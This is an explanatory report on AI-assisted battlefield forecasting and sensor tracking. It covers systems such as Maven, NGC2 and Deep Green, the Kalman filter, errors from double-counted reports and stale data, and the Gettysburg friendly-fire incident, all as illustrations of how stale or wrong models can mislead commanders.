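# Real-time AI situational awareness on the battlefield: updating forecasts from sensor data, and the risk of stale or wrong models

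## What a continuously updated battle forecast is, and what exists today

A continuously updated battle forecast comes from a military decision aid, which is software that runs during an operation. The software takes in reports from sensors and units, keeps an estimate of where everything is, projects what may happen next, and revises the commander's plans as events depart from them. Military staffs have long done this work by hand, using maps, radios and debate among officers over what the enemy will do. A staff might redraw its forecast twice a day, while software could update it every few minutes.

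In late 2026, armed forces use AI on a large scale to show what is happening on the battlefield and to match weapons to targets. The public evidence of AI keeping a set of contingency plans current throughout a battle consists of prototypes, exercises and announcements.

### The planning vocabulary

Suppose a brigade (a few thousand soldiers) has to cross a river and hold a town on the far bank by dawn. It can build a bridge at a northern site close to the town, or drive through a ford farther south. An enemy armored reserve is somewhere beyond the town. Planners have a name for each thing the brigade's staff must keep up to date.

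| Term | Meaning | In the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Course of action (COA) | One candidate plan for accomplishing a mission | Bridge the river in the north, or ford it in the south |
| Branch | A contingency option inside a plan, for use if events depart from what planners expected | If the enemy reserve moves toward the northern site, the brigade switches to the ford |
| Sequel | A plan for the operation that follows, which depends on how the current one ends | With most of its strength left, the brigade drives on to a road junction; badly worn down, it digs in and lets another brigade pass through |
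| Decision point | The moment or event by which a commander must choose between options | At 02:00 the lead column reaches a fork in the road, and beyond it there is no time to turn back |
| Common operational picture | One display of the situation that several headquarters share | The map on which the brigade, its engineers and the division above it see the same symbols |
| Running estimate | A staff section's continuing assessment of whether the operation is going to plan and whether the next one remains possible | The engineer officer's tally of bridge sections, river depth and hours of work left |

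Branches multiply quickly. Two crossing sites, three possible moves by the enemy reserve and two river levels make twelve situations, and a staff has time to write proper plans for only a few of them before nightfall.

### The loop, and Endsley's three levels

The American engineer Mica Endsley, who studied fighter pilots and later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, set out the standard account of situational awareness in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the river, a drone camera provides the first level when it picks up eight vehicles on a road. Someone reaches the second level by recognizing that the vehicles are the armored reserve and threaten the northern site, and the third by projecting that they will arrive at about 04:00, before the engineers finish the bridge.

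In a decision aid, sensors support perception. Sensor fusion software, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, supports perception and part of understanding. The set of possible futures supports projection. Plan generators come after all three because Endsley separated decision and action from awareness. Endsley was also describing what a person knows, so a commander can glance at a correct forecast on a screen and still lack situational awareness.

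In one turn of the loop, a drone might find the enemy reserve parked in a wood at 23:00. The forecasting software works through possible futures from there and estimates a 20 percent chance that the reserve will reach the northern site before dawn. At 00:30 a drone films vehicles leaving the wood. The fusion software adds this report to its track of the reserve, which is its running estimate of the force's position, motion and identity. The track now points north, so the forecast rises to 60 percent.

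Meanwhile, rain has raised the river and the lighter vehicles would now flood at the ford, so the branch plan that the staff wrote at noon no longer works. The plan generator produces a new version in which those vehicles follow later by ferry. The commander sees the options and their odds at 01:40, twenty minutes before the column reaches the fork, and turns the column south. The drones go with it, so few new reports come in from the northern road and the estimate of the enemy reserve grows steadily less certain.

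That last step makes the problem harder than weather forecasting, because the commander's choice changes what the enemy does and what the sensors can see, while a weather forecast doesn't affect the storm or the weather stations. In the late 2000s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to automate the whole loop in a program named Deep Green.

### Old data, a wrong model, and a person who relies on either

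Suppose the brigade's software still shows the enemy reserve in the wood at 00:45 because the drone's report has not arrived. That position is stale, meaning it was correct when the drone recorded it but is no longer true. Old records were also involved in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Now suppose the position is current, but the software predicts the reserve's movement from exercises in which armored columns kept to the roads, and this enemy drives across country. This is model mismatch, a difference between the conditions a model was built for and those it is used in. Both errors look the same on the screen, as an arrow in the wrong place, but they need different fixes. Another drone pass corrects the position but not the assumption about movement, and even a perfect movement model gives a precise but wrong forecast if it starts from a position ninety minutes old.

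Either error does harm only when somebody acts on it. An officer who has seen the forecast prove right ten nights in a row may stop asking when a drone last saw the reserve. Researchers call it overtrust when people rely on a system more than its reliability justifies, and automation bias when they accept its output and discount contrary evidence or stop looking for it.

The Vietnam War shows how these faults can combine. The Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that units inflated the counts to please their superiors. Even accurate counts would have been a poor measure of progress, because they did not measure the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. According to a later account that Gallitelli cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body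 count was an effective measure, but the Pentagon relied on it anyway.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish two jobs that military decision-support software can do: building an operational picture from scattered data, and generating, evaluating and ranking courses of action. They warn that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. Similarly, success at building an operational picture is weak evidence that software can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action well.

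The Maven Smart System mostly does the first. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main software integrator. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it puts drone video, radar, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result.

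Pentagon officials describe this as "coming up with a course of action", but they use the term much more narrowly than planners do. They mean pairing a target with something that can hit it, whereas the brigade at the river needs a plan for a whole night. Al-Monitor (2026) described Maven as "taking a snapshot of the operational theater" to find the best way to strike a specific target, and such a snapshot can be very good without including a forecast.

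Maven has planning functions. Palantir's own list of Maven's capabilities, which CSIS reviewed, includes "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" and generative AI. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that Maven was expanding into modeling and simulation (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). None of these accounts describes Maven holding a set of branches and sequels and revising them as a fight goes on.

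Maven's use has grown quickly, from about 50,000 people in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes these figures to a senior Pentagon official speaking at a conference. Since July, all Marine units have had to file their operational reports through ODIN, a tool inside Maven. Marines enter structured data instead of writing situation reports, and the software compiles the data into what *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) describes as a continuously updated view of operations. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an October order extended Maven accounts to authorized personnel at every echelon of the commands it covers.

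NATO has its own Maven, which reached initial operating capability in 2026 and is open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, the alliance's operational command. But Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* of fellow officers who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

The best-known figures for Maven measure the number of targets struck and the number of people needed. By Stanley's account, it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or roughly 340 a day. In exercises, about 20 people using it matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Those are large gains, but the figures do not measure how often Maven's picture of the battlefield was right, and they are not about forecasting.

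Much of the planning around Maven is also slower than the live map. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour cycle by which US commanders plan each day's air missions, which means the plans rest on guidance that is three days old. Staffs have done much of the coordination in spreadsheets and slides that are almost impossible to keep up to date, and the process struggles when a commander wants dozens of targets moved up with only a day or two's notice.

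The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control program (NGC2) is at an earlier stage. It aims to replace separate systems for artillery, intelligence, logistics and other functions with one stack of applications, data and AI, computing infrastructure and communications links. As of April 2026, the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and the 25th in Hawaii were prototyping it, according to *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026). In a February exercise, ground and air sensors sent data to a shared platform, which passed it to the artillery's software and the common operational picture. *US Army's NGC2 clears key milestone in Indo-Pacific* (Munoz) reported that the 25th has since used the prototype at the Balikatan exercises in the Philippines.

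NGC2 uses AI mainly for perception. The 4th Infantry Division has trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decides whether to fire (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). A brigade at a river would also have limited storage and computing power. An Army project manager said in the same article that AI at the strategic level has almost unlimited amounts of both, while "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

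Thunderforge is the only one of the three meant mainly for planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced it in March 2025 for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe, with Scale AI as lead contractor. According to the official description quoted in DefenseScoop (2025), it combines language models, simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming". Breaking Defense (2025) noted that without it, staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling data out of incompatible systems before they can compare courses of action.

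Thunderforge was first tested as a planning tool. An official of the Pacific command said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the command was using a language model to assess courses of action and "eventually" wanted help in seeing "what's going on in the fight". The command tried parts of Thunderforge in a tabletop exercise that June. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes an early-stage project in which several AI agents criticize a human plan and flag weaknesses. It also warns that a model could produce a plan that looks convincing but sends a warship through Australia. That concern was about the models of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A later paper hosted by Scale AI still describes AI-enabled wargaming as "a very small part" of military wargaming,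 with scattered experiments and too little comparative evidence. Scale AI sells such tools, so this admission runs against its commercial interest.

### Continuous replanning, so far

Public sources describe no fielded system that continuously regenerates branches and sequels during an operation. The nearest candidate is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promised AI agents that "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The announcement does not mention branches, sequels or the odds of different futures, and it promises testing but gives no results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites a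 Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program, who said that just keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

Experiments come closer to the river crossing. The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT generates and compares whole plans, and officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as an experimental testbed that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. In an Air Force experiment covered by DefenseScoop (2025), participants practiced "dynamic mission re-planning" while the organizers added threats, bad weather and air base closures.

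Classified systems may do more, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that secrecy limits their view of what is in use. Even so, one of their proposals suggests that ordinary planning still has far to go. They want Maven to keep a draft ammunition order for artillery units, revised with every new fire mission and ready for a commander to send. This is far simpler than a branch for a river crossing, and in July 2026 they wrote that it did not exist. The main obstacle they found was access to data, because much of what such a plan needs is in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units.

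## Turning sensor reports into a picture of the present

The brigade's forecast at the river started from a track of the enemy reserve, so any error in the track carried over into the forecast. Tracking software updates its tracks in a repeating cycle. It finds objects in each sensor's signal, predicts where the objects it already follows should be by now, matches each new report to a track, and corrects that track. Software or an operator also gives the track an identity, such as "enemy armored vehicle" or "friendly aircraft".

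### Detection

A radar first produces a map of echo strength, on which a small boat may be only slightly brighter than the waves around it. The software marks a detection wherever the echo passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software less likely to miss the boat but causes more false alarms from waves. Standard detectors compare each cell of the map with the average of its neighbors, so the threshold rises in rough water and the rate of false alarms stays roughly constant. The software then groups neighboring detections into one point and passes it on as a report.

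Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar*, replaced the standard detector with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They tested it on simulated sea radar with three targets. When the targets' echoes were only about twice as strong as the background, the standard detector rarely found all three, even when the researchers gave the tracker the targets' starting positions. The transformer found them, but it took 0.66 seconds per radar map, compared with 0.27 for the standard detector. The targets also stayed well apart, unlike vehicles in a convoy.

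A missed detection is hard to correct later. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026) points out that a tracker that works from point detections cannot use anything the detector left out. Some methods therefore track objects directly in the raw signal. Decoys and unfamiliar conditions also cause detection errors.

### Predicting and correcting

Most trackers use a Bayesian filter, which holds a probability distribution over where an object might be. The distribution spreads out while no sensor detects the object and narrows when a report arrives. The Kalman filter, the most common kind, describes the distribution with a best estimate and a variance. It needs one model of how the object moves and another of how its true position produces a noisy measurement.

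Suppose a drone loses sight of one of the enemy reserve's vehicles, which was moving at about 10 m/s on a straight road. The track gives the vehicle's position to within 10 m and its speed to within 2 m/s. Both figures are standard deviations, their errors are independent, and there is no other noise. A minute later, another sensor reports the vehicle's position to within 50 m. In the table, x is position, v is speed, t is time, z is the new report and R is the report's variance.

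| Step | Equation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the position | x′ = x + vt | 600 m farther along the road |
| Predict the variance | P = σₓ² + t²σᵥ² | 10² + 60² × 2² = 14,500 m², or a standard deviation of about 120 m |
| Weight the report | K = P / (P + R) | 14,500 / (14,500 + 2,500), or about 0.85 |
| Correct the position | x″ = x′ + K(z − x′) | A report 100 m ahead of the prediction moves the estimate forward by 85 m |
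| Correct the variance | P″ = (1 − K)P | About 2,130 m², or a standard deviation of about 46 m |

Almost all of the 120 m uncertainty comes from the speed error. Knowing the starting position perfectly would have reduced it by less than half a meter. After ten minutes without a sighting, the uncertainty would be about 1,200 m.

The report also improves the speed estimate, even without a second speed measurement. A vehicle found ahead of its predicted position has probably been going faster than estimated. In the example, the speed uncertainty falls from 2 m/s to about 0.8 m/s, so another minute without a sighting would leave the position uncertain by about 93 m instead of 120 m.

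All of this depends on the vehicle keeping a steady speed. Real filters add variance for braking and bumps, but a turn onto a side road needs a different motion model. Tracking software usually runs several filters in parallel, one for steady motion, one for acceleration and others for turns. After each report, it gives more weight to the filters that predicted the report best.

### Checking a report against the prediction

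The software also uses the gap between a report and the prediction to test the filter. It squares the gap and divides the result by the gap's expected variance, P + R. In one dimension, if the models are right, this normalized squared error averages 1 and stays below 3.84 in 95 percent of cases.

Now suppose the new report puts the vehicle 300 m from its predicted position. The normalized squared error is 90,000 / 17,000, or about 5.3, which is above the threshold. The report may be wrong, it may belong to another vehicle, or the vehicle may have moved in a way the motion model doesn't allow for. The gap could also be due to chance, since about one correct report in fifty would land at least this far out. This one error isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but several such reports in a row would be much stronger evidence of a fault.

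If the software skips the check, it moves the estimate by about 256 m and still gives an uncertainty of 46 m, so the commander sees a small circle in what may be the wrong place. The equation for the corrected variance does not include the reported value, so a report that contradicts the prediction shrinks the uncertainty exactly as much as one that confirms it.

The check is also weakest when the track is most uncertain. After ten minutes without a sighting, the same 300 m gap gives a normalized squared error of only 0.06, so almost any vehicle on that stretch of road would pass the check.

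### Matching reports to tracks, and swapped tracks

With several vehicles in view, the software has to decide which report belongs to which track. Some reports come from new objects or are false alarms, and some tracks get no report. The normalized squared error is used to score each possible pairing. Some trackers choose the best set of pairings immediately, while others keep several possible sets until later reports resolve the ambiguity. Keeping several sets takes more computation as the ambiguity grows.

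Suppose a friendly scout car and an enemy vehicle pass through the same wooded junction, and each has a track with an uncertainty of 120 m. A report arrives 40 m from one predicted position and 60 m from the other. Both pairings pass the check easily, and the odds between them are about 51 to 49. If the software picks the wrong pairing, the two tracks swap vehicles, which puts the friendly symbol on the enemy vehicle. Later reports still fit well and pass the check, because each symbol is still following a real vehicle.

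Liu and Dai (2026), in *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking*, trained a neural network to do the matching and correction together. They tested it on simulated scenes with up to 16 objects, an average of 5 to 15 false reports per frame, and detection rates of 85 to 95 percent. The network's error score, which combines position errors, missed objects and false tracks, was 0.88. The best classical tracker scored 1.07, even though it had the simulation's true settings. The network took 31 milliseconds per frame, compared with 81 for the classical tracker. Much of the network's advantage came from a rule that makes two tracks less likely to share one report. Without the rule, the penalty for false tracks in the hardest scenes rose more than fivefold.

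According to Liu and Dai, the network's main limitation is prolonged ambiguity. When a report could belong to either of two tracks, the network blends the possibilities into a single estimate. If a vehicle has taken either a northern or a southern road, that estimate can fall in the fields between them. Marking both possible positions would be more useful to a commander.

### What learned filters gain, and when they fail

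Machine learning suits vehicles that keep turning and accelerating, because a network can learn movement patterns that are hard to write as equations. *IMMNet* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put neural networks inside the parallel-filter method and cut the average error on simulated aircraft from 1.32 m to 0.29 m. With badly chosen noise settings, the classical version's error rose to between 3.3 m and 4.6 m. But the comparison probably overstates the network's advantage, because the training and test flights came from the same generator, and the best classical version used a fixed sensor noise of 4 m while the true value varied between 1 m and 7 m.

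*Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) compares three filters on data from a simulated radar that follows a turning target. One radar return in ten had a large false offset of the kind that reflections can cause. The filters were a classical one; KalmanNet, an earlier learned filter in which a network chooses the weight K; and the paper's own hybrid, which keeps the classical equations and uses networks to adjust them.

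| Method | Position error, clean returns | Position error, false returns | Position error, all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone | 52 m | 355 m | 122 m |
| Classical filter | 90 m | 115 m | 92 m |
| KalmanNet | 53 m | 355 m | 123 m |
| Ko and Shafieezadeh's hybrid | 74 m | 93 m | 76 m |

KalmanNet's errors were almost the same as the raw radar's. It had learned to follow each return closely, which works well unless a return is false. The classical filter was less accurate on clean returns but gave less weight to sudden jumps.

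Other evidence favors learned filters. *Motion Estimation for Multi-Object Tracking using KalmanNet with Semantic-Independent Encoding* (2025) reports that learned filters beat a Kalman filter even when the test noise was up to eight times larger or smaller than in training. That test changed the amount of noise, while Ko and Shafieezadeh's included occasional large false readings, which are plausible in battle. None of these studies used battlefield data.

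Ko and Shafieezadeh also used real recordings from 11 indoor drone-racing flights to test calibration, or whether a filter's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The classical filter's 95 percent intervals contained the drone's true position and speed only 2.8 percent of the time. A version of KalmanNet that estimates its own uncertainty reached 53.9 percent, and the hybrid reached 91.2 percent. The average position error was 0.55 m for the classical filter and 0.43 m for the hybrid, so a filter can be far more overconfident than another while being only slightly less accurate. One likely cause of the overconfidence is that the filters predicted the drone's motion from its accelerometer and then corrected the prediction with speeds calculated from the same accelerometer.

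### One sighting counted twice

Armies create the same problem when they report a single sighting through two channels. For example, a drone crew enters a vehicle into the artillery's system, and an intelligence cell watching the same video files its own report. If the brigade's software treats these as independent reports, each accurate to 50 m, the stated uncertainty in the earlier example falls to 34 m. The real error is about 47 m, because both reports come from the same observation. Ten copies of the sighting would reduce the stated uncertainty to 16 m but leave the real error at about 49 m.

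Reports can also be partly dependent. Two analysts who watch the same video share the camera's pointing error but make their own mistakes in reading the image. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which k equally accurate reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise the total above 2.

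Two headquarters that repeatedly exchange and combine estimates can become far too confident in them. *State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which the only real data is one original estimate. Each exchange lowers the stated uncertainty, which eventually approaches zero, much as a rumor comes to seem true when people hear it from several acquaintances.

One remedy is for each headquarters to send only what it has learned since a shared starting estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, shows that the combined result then matches what a central station would calculate from the raw measurements. But every headquarters has to agree on the starting estimate, which is difficult when radio links keep dropping.

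When nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, engineers can use a cautious rule called covariance intersection. It calculates the variance P of the combined estimate from 1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B, where P_A and P_B are the variances of estimates A and B, and ω is between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to 1, combining equally good estimates does not reduce the variance. If both have a variance of 1, the result also has a variance of 1, whereas ordinary fusion gives 0.5. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) calls that reduction unjustified if the estimates are copies. However, covariance intersection is too cautious when the reports are independent. Combining two independent reports accurate to 50 m should reduce the uncertainty to about 35 m, but the rule leaves it at 50 m.

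Language models face the same problem when they combine written reports. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources, each report with a 65 percent chance of being right, and told the models how dependent the reports were. They then added an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their probabilities had been almost exactly right but were now typically off by about 21 percentage points, because counting each source once discarded two thirds of the evidence. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. A blanket rule against double counting is therefore a poor substitute for a record of where each report came from.

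### No reports and no enemy

When a drone flies over a wood and detects no vehicle, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the drone was to detect a vehicle if one was there. Trackers include this as a detection probability, which Sweeney and colleagues set at 98 percent in their simulation. At that setting, if a track has a 90 percent probability of being a real vehicle, one pass without a detection lowers the probability to 15 percent, and a second lowers it to less than 1 percent.

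If trees reduce the real chance of detection to 50 percent, the first empty pass should lower the probability only to 82 percent. If the camera never covered that part of the wood, the probability should stay at 90 percent. A tracker therefore needs a record of which areas each sensor covered and how likely it was to detect a target there, as well as what it detected. Sweeney and colleagues used the 98 percent setting with both detectors, although the standard one rarely found all of the weakest targets.

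At the river, the brigade's drones went south with the column, and reports from the northern road stopped. Software that deletes tracks after a few minutes without a report would show that road as empty, even though only the drones' location had changed. A late report leaves the same gap in the data.

### Identity, and the Gettysburg

New reports keep correcting a track's position, but its identity may come from a single event, such as a reply from an aircraft's transponder or an operator's judgment. The software then carries that label forward, so a wrong label can last as long as the track. A correct label can also be lost if the radar loses the object and starts a new track when it finds it again. The consistency check catches neither problem because it only compares positions.

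On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defense. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describe the condition of the systems that should have identified the jets.

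| System | What it provides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | A data link on which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities | Repeated losses in the preceding days and hours, including an outage from about 6 to 9 p.m. |
| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | Coded transponder replies from friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults, including stale replies on the display and replies that did not match the tracks shared between ships |
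| SPY-1 | The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage during a helicopter landing, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D Hawkeye | Radar coverage from an aircraft overhead | Radar problems |

Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the cruiser fired at about 11:25 p.m., so its outage alone cannot explain the shooting. The crew's beliefs mattered more. Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook the first one for an anti-ship cruise missile.

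The new shift made the same kind of mistake as with the empty wood by treating a missing reply from a faulty IFF system as if the system were working. Suppose, for illustration, that a contact has an 80 percent chance of being friendly and that a working system gets a reply from 99 percent of friendly aircraft. If no reply comes, the chance that the contact is friendly drops to about 4 percent. If a faulty system gets replies from only half of friendly aircraft, the same missing reply lowers the chance only to about 67 percent.

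The crew may have correctly identified the jet earlier that night. Before the Navy published its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, gave an account based on unnamed sources in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO. He wrote that one operator had received a valid coded reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter, and when the radar picked up the jet again, an operator labeled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer system.

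The Navy's official summary of the findings blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and does not mention the equipment. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation found people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. That criticism is fair, but the equipment was a serious problem too. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software fault affected ships "across the board", and the service has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system. A prominent warning that IFF was unreliable would have shown the new shift how little the missing reply meant.

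Friendly fire remains a problem. It brought down an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, according to US Central Command. The published accounts of the Gettysburg case describe no AI forecasting, but a forecasting system would have taken its labels from the same picture and projected a missile attack from a jet that was coming in to land.

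## Keeping a set of possible futures and updating their odds

A track shows where the enemy reserve is now, but the brigade also needs to know where the reserve could be by dawn. If the software made only one forecast, the staff would have no plan whenever that forecast was wrong. Designers therefore have the software keep several possible futures and update their odds as reports come in. The fullest public design is DARPA's Deep Green, which the agency opened to bidders on 16 July 2007, according to Nextgov's *DARPA wants better decision-making on battlefield* (2007).

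The program's manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in an infantry brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, Surdu describes surprise as a point in a battle when the commander has no options. By that definition, whether an attack is a surprise depends on whether the commander has a workable branch ready, not on whether anyone expected the attack. Deep Green was meant to find the futures for which the commander had no plan while there was still time to write one.

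### The three parts of Deep Green

Officers would draw a plan on a map and describe it aloud, and software called the Commander's Associate would turn the sketch into a detailed course of action. During the operation, the software would show the commander upcoming choices and where each might lead.

Blitzkrieg would take the options for all sides and generate many futures from them. Surdu told AFCEA that most combat models tend toward the middle of the statistical curve, so analysts have to run them hundreds or thousands of times and sort the results into groups. Blitzkrieg would generate these groups directly. If two forces met, one side might collapse quickly in one future. In another, the losing side might break off and leave the winner to decide whether to pursue. In a third, both might withdraw after heavy losses. Averaging these futures would show moderate losses on both sides, which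 happens in none of them.

Crystal Ball would run the process once the battle began. According to the solicitation quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, it would take live data from the Army's command systems and update the likelihood of each future. It would drop futures that became very unlikely, prompt the commander for new options in those becoming more likely, and identify approaching decision points.

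People would write most of the options, because DARPA had found that leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". The agency planned only modest work on automatic generation, starting with variations on human plans. In the first year, the system had to analyze three options for each side and present the results in under 30 minutes, with a goal of three minutes by the end of the third year.

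### The futures graph

DARPA hired two contractors, SAIC and BAE Systems, to develop full versions. Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues describe SAIC's design in *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*. A plan starts as a chain of tasks. Each task has an estimated duration, a stopping condition, and links to the tasks that could follow, with a probability on each link. The stopping condition can be a time, a place, a meeting with another unit, or an event such as coming under fire.

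As the software simulates the plan, the chain branches into a futures graph. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. If the enemy reserve has a 60 percent chance of driving north, and then a 50 percent chance of arriving before the engineers finish the bridge, that path has a 30 percent probability. The graph can loop, since a unit that clears a building may have to clear it again after the enemy returns. It can also contain dead ends, from which no remaining task leads to the goal.

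If each side has three options at each of three successive points, there are nine combinations per point and 729 paths in all. SAIC therefore planned to simulate the nearest and most likely futures in detail and the rest more roughly. The planning horizons in the table could be times, such as 72 hours ahead, or events, such as reaching a line on the map.

| Likelihood of the future | Up to the first horizon | Between the horizons | Beyond the second horizon |
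|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Individual vehicles and soldiers | Whole units | Rough model |
| 25–50% | Whole units | Rough model | Rough model |
| Under 25% | Rough model | Rough model | Rough model |

The percentages were placeholders, and the engineers compared the rough model to the board game Risk. Using the crudest simulation for unlikely enemy moves saves computing power, but Pratt and colleagues warn that some unlikely futures have severe consequences. For some of these cases, they planned to add a module based on RAID, an earlier DARPA program that tried to predict an opponent's moves.

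SAIC also planned to copy running simulations at each branching point, so that the shared beginning of several futures would be simulated only once. For example, simulating twelve twelve-hour futures separately takes 144 simulated hours. If they share the first six hours, simulating those hours once reduces the total to 78.

A team at the University of Southern California studied where to place the branches between possible futures. In chess, the position changes only when a player moves, but on a battlefield movement is continuous, so there is no obvious moment to start a new branch. Atkin and Cohen had already pointed out in *Using Simulation and Critical Points to Define States in Continuous Search Spaces* that dividing a continuous situation into too many states makes the search unmanageable.

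The team therefore divided time into "fluents", periods in which the units' activities do not interfere with each other. A fluent ends when units interfere with each other, or when one completes its mission or reaches its goal. Somebody then has to choose a new action. An enemy reserve's forty-minute drive along an empty road can be a single fluent, and the software can calculate where it ends without simulating every minute.

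The researchers tried this in Arena War, a digital game in which the last survivor wins. According to *Beyond Chess*, from USC Information Sciences Institute, a player entered a plan and some expectations about the opponent. The software then regenerated its futures graphs at fixed intervals during play, looking for threats early enough for the player to respond. The team said the method was very efficient and could "play a mean game of Arena War", but acknowledged many unsolved problems. A game in which the player supplies the opponent's likely behavior is also much easier than the river crossing, where the enemy may do something nobody entered into the software.

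### Updating the odds

The standard way to update the odds is Bayes' rule. The new odds of each future are proportional to its old odds multiplied by the likelihood of the new report, which is the chance of getting that report if that future is the true one. The software then divides by the total so that the odds add up to 1:

new odds of future i = (old odds of i × likelihood under i) / (sum of the same product over all futures)

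Suppose the enemy reserve may attack the northern bridge site, attack the southern ford, or withdraw. A drone then films fuel trucks beside the southern road. The staff expects to see trucks there in half of southern attacks, but in only a tenth of northern attacks and a tenth of withdrawals.

| Future | Old odds | Likelihood of the report | Product | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern attack | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
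| Southern attack | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Withdrawal | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because only their ratios matter. The report was equally likely given a northern attack or a withdrawal, so a northern attack is still six times as likely as a withdrawal. Both became less likely, while the southern attack went from half as likely as the northern one to two and a half times as likely.

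The likelihoods are harder to get right than the arithmetic. One way to estimate them is to simulate 100 southern attacks and count how many put fuel trucks on that road. If the real enemy refuels differently from the simulated one, the software will shift the odds by the wrong amount, and the result will look just as precise. Counting the same drone footage twice also distorts the odds, raising the probability of a southern attack to 0.91.

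Crystal Ball would also score each future's value and flexibility, because the staff can't tell from the odds alone where to work next. Value is how good the future would be for the commander. Flexibility is presumably how much room it leaves to change course, given Surdu's idea of surprise. Suppose the brigade has a branch ready for a northern attack but none for a southern one, which is now likely and would be harmful. The software should then prompt the staff to plan for the southern attack. A withdrawal needs less attention because it would be good for the brigade and leave it several options.

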